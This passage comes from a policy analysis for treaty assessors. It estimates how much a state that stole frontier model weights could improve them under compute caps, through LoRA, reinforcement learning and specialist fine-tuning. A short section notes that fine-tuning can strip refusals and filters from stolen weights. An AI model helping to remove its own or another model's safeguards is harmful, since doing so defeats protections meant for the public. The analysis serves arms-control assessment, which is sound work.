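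LoRA saves only a modest amount of compute. The program still runs the whole model and traces errors back through it, but it no longer computes a change for every original weight. Thinking Machines calculates that a training pass takes slightly more than two thirds of the usual FLOP. For RL, this reduces compute from 8N to about 6N, so the same cap allows roughly a third more attempts.

LoRA saves much more memory than FLOP, because the frozen weights need no optimizer state. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA requires only slightly more than running it. At 16-bit precision, 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on three H100s with a little room to spare. LoRA also allowed RadixArk to fit RL on a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen3.8 onto its cluster.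 A treaty therefore cannot rely on memory limits to keep small clusters from training large models, although the training remains slow because LoRA saves so little FLOP.

For RL on math problems, Thinking Machines found that LoRA adapters matched full training even at rank 1. The largest of these experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. The proposed explanation is that each attempt gives the model only one score, or roughly one bit of information. By that reasoning, 6 million attempts provide 6 million bits. Networks can store 2 bits per parameter, so an adapter with 3 million parameters would be enough. The 625 million short attempts possible under a cap of 10^25 FLOP would need an adapter with about 300 million parameters, or 0.3% of the example model. Nobody has published a test of this reasoning at that scale.

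Other results mostly agree, though with some loss of performance. In *SRPO* (2026), LoRA reached 97.8% of full training's score on a mathematics competition while using about a third of the memory. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) recovered 95% of the improvement on grade-school math by training 120 numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters, although these problems are easy. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 120 numbers raised the score from 76% to 84%, while RL raised it to 95%.

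LoRA fell behind full training most clearly when AI judges graded answers against written criteria. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), full training scored between 29.6% and 33.0%, depending on the quality of the grading, while LoRA scored 29.5% every time. The adapters seem to have been too small to benefit from better grading. An assessor should assume that a thief using LoRA loses almost nothing on tasks that a program can grade, though a loss of a few points is more realistic where grading takes judgment.

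## Finding out what was stolen and how much training it already had

A cap of 10^23 FLOP allows the example model about 6 million short attempts, whether or not its weights were stolen. How much those attempts improve the model depends on what else the thief took and how much similar training the developer had already done.

The stolen model could be an unreleased one, like Anthropic's Model 2. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures that Anthropic published in December, lists internal models from August, September and November 2026. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the November model scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

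### What the thief may be missing

| Item | What its absence costs the thief |
|---|---|
| Finished model | The developer's RL, which the thief must redo from an earlier version of the weights |
| Pretrained weights from before RL | The chance to redo post-training from the start in a different way |
| Optimizer state | A short warm-up, and some numerical precision |
| Training code | Engineering time and some failed runs |
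| RL tasks and graders | The work of building thousands of tasks and scoring them reliably, probably the largest cost |
| Training data | Little for RL, but a lot for further pretraining |
| Serving software | Slow or faulty generation until engineers write a replacement |
| Staff know-how | Experiments to rediscover what the developer already knew |

Developers who publish weights rarely publish the optimizer state, so most people fine-tune public models without it. Its running averages build up again early in the new run. Losing the high-precision copy of the weights could matter more. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training program that keeps 32-bit weights and a serving version that stores the expert layers, which hold most of the weights, at 4 bits. A thief who copied the serving version could convert its weights to a longer format for training but could not recover the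 detail lost in rounding. That loss is probably small, because DeepSeek trains the model to work at 4 bits.

Outsiders have replaced missing training code before. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a public model with 284 billion parameters, on 128 Huawei Ascend chips. The run completed all 800 steps and took at most 6.5×10^19 FLOP by the 6N formula, less than a thousandth of the strictest cap.

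RL is harder to get right. Many RL systems generate attempts with one program and train on them with another. In a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, small differences between the two programs can make them select different weights, and training then adjusts weights that did not produce the attempt. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that making both programs use the same selection was crucial for stable training. DeepSeek published that fix, but a thief would have to rediscover any fixes that the source model's developer kept secret.

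Generating attempts also requires software that runs the model correctly and quickly on whatever chips the thief has. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes adapting the model to four AMD MI250 accelerators, which required fixing incorrect output as well as slow generation. The adapted model eventually generated 1,327 tokens per second across 64 simultaneous requests. The engineers had DeepSeek's published description of the architecture, but a thief might not have one for a closed model.

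Tasks and graders are harder to replace because somebody has to design them. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments (simulated workspaces in which a model can use tools and receive a score) and 85,000 prompts for V3.2. Anthropic uses thousands, according to 机器之心. Running the environments also takes infrastructure. A single DeepSeek cluster manages hundreds of thousands of isolated workspaces at once.

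Suppose the thief has a task set as large as DeepSeek's and makes 16 attempts at each prompt. Under the strictest cap, the example model could go through the whole set four or five times if the attempts are short. If they are long, the thief would run out of compute before getting through a fifth of the set.

A developer's staff also know which settings work and which ideas have failed. Scaling up post-training takes a lot of testing and high-quality data, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, by the research group Epoch AI. A thief has to pay for this testing again, and it can cost more than the run it prepares for. Epoch AI examined such spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. If a treaty counts large searches for good settings as training,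 an inexperienced team could use much of its compute allowance before it starts the run it wants.

The stolen model can do some of the missing work itself. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In one test, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. But Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. A state with capable engineers but few experienced AI researchers would therefore find it easier to replace missing code than the judgment of experienced researchers.

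### Early and late checkpoints

Developers save the weights many times during training, and each saved version is called a *checkpoint*. A thief who steals a checkpoint from before RL has the most to gain from further training, but also the most work left to do.

OpenAI's models show how large that gain can be. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on RL. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, so their pretraining was almost equally good. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

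Analysts disagree about whether o3 started from the same weights as GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o3, o1 and the GPT-5 series all did, while Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) says GPT-4.1 is the more likely base for o3. Either way, most of the improvement came after pretraining. A thief who copied GPT-4o's pretrained weights in 2024 would have had a starting point from which OpenAI gained 22 points, but would still have needed the methods, tasks and compute to achieve that gain. Copying o3 instead would have given the thief those points immediately and left less to gain from similar training.

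Experiments with small models give a rough idea of how much RL an early checkpoint can use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* calculated that the best share of a fixed pretraining and RL budget to give to RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. If 28% also held for the example model, and all of its 5×10^25 FLOP had gone into pretraining, the matching amount of RL would be about 2×10^25 FLOP. That is twice the middle cap and 200 times the strictest one. The example model is more than a hundred times larger than any in the experiments, so the true figure could be quite different. A thief could also gain a lot from less RL, since the first part usually helps most.

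### What developers now spend on post-training

In 2024, post-training could be a tiny part of a model's total training compute. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. The 5,000 hours exclude the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose outputs V3 also learned from. A year later, DeepSeek put the post-training compute for V3.2 at more than 10% of its pretraining compute.

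V3's pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP by the 6N formula. If V3.2's pretraining took about the same, a tenth of that would be three times the strictest cap. But DeepSeek compares costs, not FLOP, and chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, so RL could have used less than a tenth of the pretraining FLOP.

The figures for OpenAI's models are mostly estimates. OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that o3's RL took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, which outside estimates usually put at about 2×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates are much lower, at 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP for typical reasoning training, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Even if o3's chips ran at a quarter of their pretraining speed during RL, Redwood's guess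 would imply about 5×10^24 FLOP, five times the top of Epoch's range.

Published training details for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra give the range some support. Its reasoning training used about 140,000 H100-hours, or roughly 10^23 FLOP. At the other extreme, xAI showed a chart at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining.

Anthropic has disclosed more about its overall compute than about its RL. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic also estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). Neither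 figure gives an assessor the share used for RL.

Anthropic announced in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this total includes post-training. A thief under a cap of 10^27 FLOP could therefore use at least ten times as much compute on RL as Anthropic used to train any of those models. The largest Claude models may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP.

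For the example model, the table compares the thief's allowance with three possible amounts of post-training by the developer.

| Developer's post-training | Thief's allowance under a cap of 10^23 FLOP | Under 10^25 FLOP | Under 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of original training (5×10^23 FLOP) | One fifth as much | 20 times as much | 2,000 times as much |
| 10% (5×10^24 FLOP) | One fiftieth | Twice as much | 200 times as much |
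| 50% (2.5×10^25 FLOP) | One 250th | Two fifths | 40 times as much |

For a frontier model finished in 2026, 10% and 50% are more realistic than 1%. At either figure, a thief who simply continued the developer's RL under the strictest cap would add at most 2% to the compute already spent on post-training. To gain much more than that, the thief would need better methods or would need to train the model on something the developer had neglected.

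### Recovered ability and new ability

Some of what looks like improvement in a stolen model may be ability that the source model already had. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add external filters that block others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights can switch off the filters, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards in any model.

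Suppose an assessor asks the public version of a model 100 questions, and it refuses 40 and answers 50 of the others correctly. The same weights without refusals might answer 80 correctly. If the stolen model also answers 80 correctly, it scores 30 points higher than the public version but no higher than the original weights without refusals. The thief has recovered a useful ability but has not added a new one. An assessor who compares the stolen model only with the public version will overestimate the thief's skill at training.

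Filtering the pretraining data is different because it can keep a model from ever learning a subject. The evidence for its effectiveness is mixed. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing whole fields of science or engineering can provide more lasting protection, but removing niche topics or examples of unwanted behavior does not. They also cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's public model. Where filtering has worked, the thief needs data and expertise as well as compute to supply the missing knowledge.

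Developers also leave abilities undeveloped because they have other priorities or run out of time. DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash and later fine-tuned it again without changing its architecture. The new version overtook the larger V4-Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. DeepSeek used its own staff and tools, so this is better evidence that a released model can have room to improve than that a thief could improve it.

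If a thief trains a stolen model in a field that the developer filtered out or ignored, the result can be better than the source model in that field. But the developer might have made the same improvement easily if it had tried.

### Checklist for the assessor

1. Identify the model and the date of the copy. Ask the developer about internal models as well as public ones.
2. Find out whether the checkpoint comes from before, during or after RL, and at what precision the thief has it.
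3. Get separate compute totals for pretraining and post-training. If the developer won't provide them for a 2026 model, work with both 10% and 50% for post-training.
4. Ask what else the thief took, starting with RL tasks and graders.
5. Judge the thief's own team by the models it has already trained, especially with RL.
6. Ask which subjects the developer filtered out or did not train for, and compare the stolen model with the source model after removing its refusals.

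## Estimating the gain from reinforcement learning

Whether an extra 2% of post-training compute noticeably improves a stolen model depends on how RL turns attempts into weight updates and how much of the possible improvement the developer has already achieved.

### One step of RL

The algorithm in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is one of the simplest to follow. The model attempts the same task several times and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

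advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries a math problem four times and gets it right once, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The program changes the weights to make every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

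The program can't identify which step made an attempt succeed, so it reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution as much as the key idea. Good steps are reinforced more overall only because they appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, which is one reason RL needs so many attempts.

The training program limits how much a single batch can change the model in two ways. It compares each attempt's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced it, and stops pushing that probability further once the ratio between the two passes a set limit. It also subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could still change a lot over the whole run.

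If all four attempts are correct or all four are wrong, every difference from the average is zero, so the task teaches the model nothing. With 16 attempts per task, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure depends on how hard the task is for the model:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that a group of 16 is useful for training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
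| 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

RL therefore works best on tasks that the model sometimes solves. If the example model succeeded only once in a thousand tries, about 250 of the 16,000 long tasks possible under the strictest cap would affect its weights. Easy tasks are wasteful too, and a model that has already had a lot of RL will find many of the available tasks easy. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they permanently removed each problem once the model could solve it at least 90% of the time.

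Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences when a grader also scores style or length. Suppose four attempts are all correct but one is slightly too long, and the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. The formula gives the long one an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model from the software company Cursor, leaves out the division for this reason. Khatri and colleagues found that the division made little difference on math problems with right-or-wrong scores.

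### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-documented public run near the strictest cap. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of its V3 model and skipped supervised fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human examples of reasoning might limit what the model would try. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts per question. Programs checked math answers against known results and ran code against tests. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

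R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common answer from a set of attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The run went through its question set 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions.

Khatri and colleagues put the run's compute at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates that V3's pretraining took 3×10^24 FLOP, so the run would have taken about 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly the strictest cap. But 3.75% is also the ratio of the run's chip-hours to pretraining's (100,000 to 2.66 million), and chips do less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, so the run probably took fewer FLOP than this.

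Counting attempts supports this. R1-Zero has 37 billion active parameters and made 5.3 million attempts in training. Epoch AI read an average length of about 4,000 tokens per attempt from DeepSeek's charts, so the 8N formula gives a total of 6×10^21 FLOP. Even at 20,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be only 3×10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 6×10^23 FLOP, but it had to guess the number of attempts and assumed about a hundred times too many.

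An assessor should treat 10^23 FLOP as the upper end of the range. The example model has more active parameters, but it could still make 5.3 million attempts of 4,000 tokens each using 1.7×10^22 FLOP, which is a sixth of the strictest cap. If a thief has a pretrained checkpoint from before RL and enough good questions, that cap will not prevent a run like R1-Zero's.

The same run would improve a finished model much less. V3's pretrained version had not yet learned to work through a problem at length before answering, and R1-Zero's attempts grew much longer during training. A 2026 model stolen after RL would already have that habit. R1-Zero also improved unevenly. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek needed several more training stages, some on ordinary conversation and writing, to produce the more broadly useful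 R1.

### How much improvement is left

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how RL results improve with compute. They did most of this work with a model of 8 billion parameters, training it on math problems and testing it every 100 steps on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The share of correct attempts followed an S-shaped curve:

gain = (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

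Here C is the compute spent on RL, R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. Cmid is the compute needed to get halfway from R0 to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The curve predicts well, at least in this setting. When the team fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run, it closely matched the results up to 100,000.

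Suppose a model starts by solving a share R0 = 0.40 of the problems, with a ceiling of A = 0.60 and B = 1. After training compute of Cmid, it has gained 0.10 and solves half the problems. After 10 times Cmid, it has gained 0.182, so less than 0.02 remains. In general, the remaining gain is (A − R0) / (1 + (C / Cmid)^B).

Suppose that the developer of the example model spent 5×10^24 FLOP on RL and that this was 10 times Cmid. The table shows how many percentage points a thief could add with the same methods and kinds of tasks.

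| Thief's RL compute | Gain for the finished model | Gain for a checkpoint from before RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 | 19.0 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.8 | 20.0 |

The finished model barely improves under the strictest cap, and this result doesn't depend much on where the developer stopped training. If the developer had only reached Cmid, another 10^23 FLOP would add only 0.1 points. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow most of the remaining gain, which is small.

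Setting B = 1 favors the thief. Khatri and colleagues fitted a B of about 2 to their best method in one comparison. With that value, a model at 10 times Cmid would have only 0.2 points left to gain.

A developer could fit this curve to its own training records and tell an assessor roughly how much improvement remained when the thief copied the weights. But the fit is too imprecise to measure small differences. Across three identical runs, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction, as much as the remaining gain in the example.

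The formula also describes one model trained on one collection of tasks. A frontier model might have been trained to 10 times Cmid on competition math but have had no RL on diagnosing turbine faults. The right-hand column would be the better guide for turbine diagnosis.

### When new tasks or methods raise the ceiling

A thief who wants more than the last point or two has to raise A. Training on new tasks is the most obvious way, because each new kind of task has its own starting point and ceiling. The model must sometimes solve these tasks already, and a grader must be able to score them reliably. The tasks must also teach something that the developer's tasks did not, and an outsider may not know what the developer's tasks covered.

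Changes in method can also raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Some formulas for updating the weights had much higher ceilings than others. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but improved the final result. Using more problems in each step also improved the final result. R1-Zero's score jumped about four fifths of the way through its run, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt.

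The gains from these improvements overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed one part at a time from their complete method, most versions still ended up near the same ceiling. A developer that already uses most of the parts therefore has little to gain from adding another. A thief could benefit a lot from knowing a better method than the developer's, but with a worse one the ceiling is lower, and the thief might train for months without improving the model.

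Better pretraining helps too. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters. Scout surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth as much RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Stolen weights are so valuable under a cap partly because the same RL should achieve much more with them than with any model the thief could pretrain legally.

A thief can also continue pretraining in a chosen field before starting RL. Cursor tested this on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, giving it three amounts of extra pretraining on code and then the same RL. The versions that had become better at predicting code also scored better after RL. Composer 2 went through both stages, starting from Kimi K2.5, a public Chinese model. The extra pretraining would use part of a thief's compute allowance, and the treaty might count it under a different limit.

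### Does RL create ability or make it reliable?

A thief can surpass the source model by a wide margin only if RL teaches the stolen copy to do new things. Some researchers think RL mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do. Researchers usually test this with *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the trained model solves more tasks on the first attempt, but the original solves just as many when both get a hundred attempts, training has made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

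Yue and colleagues (2025) are the best-known source for this view. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) recounts that they and others found that RL often lowers a model's pass@k. This can happen because RL favors approaches that usually work. Suppose an odd problem can be solved only with an unusual approach, which the original model tries 2% of the time. In 128 attempts, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem. If RL reduces the use of that approach to 0.1%, the chance falls to 12%, even though the model has improved on ordinary problems.

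Later small-scale experiments support Yue's side. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. When the pre-RL model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. Much of the benefit of short RL runs came from better answer formatting, though longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

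RL also seems to change little of what a model writes. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers let the original model write most of a solution and inserted the trained model's tokens only at a few points where the original was unsure. This recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. For one model, a short opening cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from RL.

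By contrast, ProRL concluded that long training had produced solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Khatri and colleagues report that the project trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 chip-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. If ProRL's conclusion is right, some of the negative results may come from runs that stopped too early.

Composer 2 provides evidence from a much larger model, with 32 billion active parameters and over a trillion in total. On coding tasks that Cursor kept out of training, both the average score and the best score out of K attempts rose throughout RL. Cursor concludes that RL was expanding the range of problems the model could solve. If so, a thief might also be able to use RL to add capabilities that a stolen model lacks. But the strength of this evidence depends on K, because only a large K can rule out the possibility that RL just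 made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. For example, if training raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 10%, the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts rises from 8% to 57%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that RL makes a model better at simple steps, which the model can then combine into long solutions that it could not produce before. If so, both sides are partly right. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 55 million attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises the reliability of each step to 95%, it will succeed about once in 13. The strictest cap allows only 6 million short attempts, so anyone working under it would probably never have seen the model succeed without RL, even if the ability was already there in principle.

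For this reason, I would not expect the dispute to matter equally for every kind of task.

Both sides agree that RL improves reliability, which is most of what a user wants for long jobs that have to run unattended. A more reliable version of the source model may not help, however, with a scientific problem that no model has ever solved.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that RL makes a model more consistent on tasks it already solves and may produce new behavior on tasks just beyond its ability. The review also notes that distillation from a stronger model does increase pass@k, which suggests that some gains require outside knowledge. A thief who has stolen the best model available would have trouble finding a stronger one to distill from.

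To estimate the gain, an assessor can have the developer run the source model on a sample of the tasks that matter, perhaps several hundred times each. RL will probably make the model more reliable on tasks it solves occasionally. Tasks it never solves produce no training signal, so the thief would need easier versions to build up from, better training data or a different method.

### Evidence from frontier models

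Most of these experiments used small models and math problems. Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss and ability covers leading models and a broad set of benchmarks, but it is much less controlled. In it, o3 outscored GPT-4o, which had almost the same loss, and GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Each company measures loss on its own data, so losses can be meaningfully compared within a company but not between OpenAI and Anthropic. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability but does not limit how much post-training can improve the model.

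The figures don't include the RL compute used, so they can't show how much improvement a given number of FLOP produces. The only available clue is the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, which added 6.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the earlier step from GPT-4o to o1. This is consistent with diminishing returns, but OpenAI also improved its methods and data between o1 and o3, and a point on the index may not represent the same improvement at every level.

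GPT-4.5 combined strong pretraining with a modest score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked time for more post-training because of pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. A thief with no product deadline might have been able to improve GPT-4.5 more than o3, so the model with the highest score isn't necessarily the best one to steal.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how quickly post-training improves models over time by comparing public reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best public models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, if the best public models gained 10 points in a year, a model with the same quality of pretraining but a year's newer post-training would gain about 5.

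By that estimate, a thief who kept up with public methods could overtake the source model but would still fall behind developers who were also improving their pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the trend applies to closed frontier models. The trend also reflects the amount of compute developers chose to use for post-training, and a thief under a strict cap could not use nearly as much.

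## Estimating the gain from supervised fine-tuning on specialist data

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model sometimes gets right. A stolen model that has never seen a navy's maintenance records won't learn their contents from graded attempts, however many it makes. It might learn them from training on the records themselves, and a state may own many documents that the developer never had.

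### What each kind of training adds

*Continued pretraining* uses the same next-word prediction as the original pretraining, but on a large collection of specialist documents. It mainly adds knowledge, such as a field's facts and vocabulary. Fine-tuning on worked examples, like the ten thousand turbine answers, mainly teaches format and habits, such as how long an answer should be or what to check before giving it. In distillation, a teacher model writes the examples, so the student model can also pick up some of the teacher's skill at working through a problem.

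Park, In and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge and habits each contribute in *SALUTE*. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters for defense work and tested it on multiple-choice questions about US military doctrine and news. The original model got 72.0% right. Continued pretraining alone raised this to 78.5%, and fine-tuning on worked examples alone raised it to 80.3%. Doing both raised it to 85.1%, so the two kinds of training taught mostly different things. A final stage, which trained the model to prefer the better of two answers, added another point. The test questions came from the same automated process as the training examples, though from different passages, which probably inflates the trained model's score.

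### Archives run out before compute does

At 6N FLOP per token, the strictest cap allows the example model about 170 billion tokens of any of these kinds of training. Specialist archives are usually much smaller. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public documents from the US armed services and the Department of War, totaling 126 million tokens. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) used 400 million tokens of company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) used 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text from the web. OpenAI's *Harvey*, a case study of a custom model for the legal AI company Harvey, reports that a collection covering all US case law has about 10 billion tokens.

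| Specialist text | Tokens | FLOP for one pass by the example model | Passes possible under a cap of 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military publications | 126 million | 7.6×10^19 | 1,300 |
| US company filings | 400 million | 2.4×10^20 | 420 |
| German medical text | 9.5 billion | 5.7×10^21 | 18 |
| US case law | 10 billion | 6×10^21 | 17 |

A single pass through any of these would use less than 10^22 FLOP, the level above which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a state to report a run in advance. A state would need 125 million reports of a thousand words each to use up the strictest cap in one pass. Sensor readings and computer logs could reach that volume, but they are repetitive, so a language model would probably learn much less from each token.

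Training on the same text repeatedly helps only up to a point. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's public gpt-oss-20b on military material and found that five to ten passes gave the best balance between military and general performance. Ten passes over US case law would take 6×10^22 FLOP, still under the strictest cap.

Worked examples need even less compute. FitzGerald and colleagues used 1.6 million question-and-answer records. If each record had a thousand tokens, training the example model on them for ten passes would take about 10^22 FLOP. Distilling from a million answers of 20,000 tokens each would take about the same, not counting the compute the teacher model needs to generate them. Raising the cap from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP would therefore make little difference to a thief who has good specialist text but no use for more RL.

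### Continued pretraining before RL

The clearest evidence that continued pretraining helps later RL is still Cursor's experiment on a smaller Qwen model, in which versions with lower loss on code earned higher rewards after identical RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* identifies the starting model as Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which was already a coding specialist, so the result suggests that further training in a field can help even after the developer has trained the model in it. But three versions of one model are a small sample. Cursor also compared them after a fixed number of steps, so we can't tell whether continued pretraining raised the highest reward RL could reach or only helped the model approach it faster. If a thief's compute cap allows enough RL to get close to that maximum, continued pretraining would help only by raising it.

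Further training also brings diminishing returns. When Cursor trained the much larger Kimi K2.5 on code, the model's loss fell with the logarithm of the amount of training, so each equal improvement took several times as much training as the last. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) finds that the benefit of further pretraining levels off in models that have already had a lot of it, as most frontier models have.

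A developer with the same documents could use them better. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a one-billion-parameter model, mixing a small share of specialist text into pretraining worked better than saving it all for fine-tuning. A thief can't do this without repeating the pretraining, which for the example model would take 500 times the compute allowed under the strictest cap.

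### What a state might hold that the developer lacked

Frontier models have already learned much of what is public. In the test by Park and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 92.2% without any of their defense training, while their finished model scored 86.0%. A state is more likely to gain an advantage from unpublished material, such as classified reports, weapons test records or logs from radar stations and power grids. Records of failed tests could be especially useful, since people seldom publish them.

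The US government evidently expects some benefit from such data. The Decoder reports that the Department of War plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified material, which models could previously read but not be trained on. The department first wants to see how well the models do with unclassified data. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* credits the story to *MIT Technology Review*. Neither The Decoder nor Engadget gives any results. If the trial goes ahead, it could give American negotiators a better estimate than any public study can of how much a stolen model would gain from another state's archives.

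In the closest public test, Harvey and a partner company, Engram, trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 100 million tokens of records from a made-up law firm. Models without knowledge of the firm had to search the files again for every question. After training, which also produced a set of written notes, the model met over 15% more of the grading criteria and used 58% fewer tokens. A state with large archives could therefore gain from training on them even if the model can already search them. Harvey used no customer data, so the test is evidence about unfamiliar records, not real secrets.

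Harvey's earlier case-law model shows how large the gain can be when the starting model is weak in a subject. Lawyers from ten large firms preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete. Harvey had already tried ordinary fine-tuning and document search, and neither had been enough. A thief should expect a smaller gain, because a 2026 frontier model is a much stronger starting point than GPT-4 was.

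FitzGerald and colleagues make the strongest claim for military data. They report that their 20-billion-parameter model roughly matches GPT-5 on military questions. Their company keeps its four tests secret, and it wrote three of them with help from AI, using a version of the process that produced its training data. A former US Army cyber expert wrote the fourth from scratch. On that test's 142 questions, the company's model had an error rate 39% higher than GPT-5's at medium reasoning effort, although the sample was too small to establish a real difference. The model may match GPT-5 on questions that resemble its training data, but the results are weak evidence of general military skill.

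### When a newer general model overtakes the specialist

Specialist models usually beat the models they came from, but newer general models often catch up. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on medical tasks. Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, against 0.461 for the general model it came from. The Chinese medical model Baichuan-M2 had 0.552, against 0.500 for its base, Qwen2.5 32B. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model, narrowly passed Baichuan-M2 on tasks with checkable answers, with 0.559, but Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on open-ended tasks. General models from Google and OpenAI led overall.

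*LiveMedBench* (2026) found a wider gap. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical model, and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%. This is consistent with the finding that medical training helps, because MedGemma was not built from GPT-5.2.

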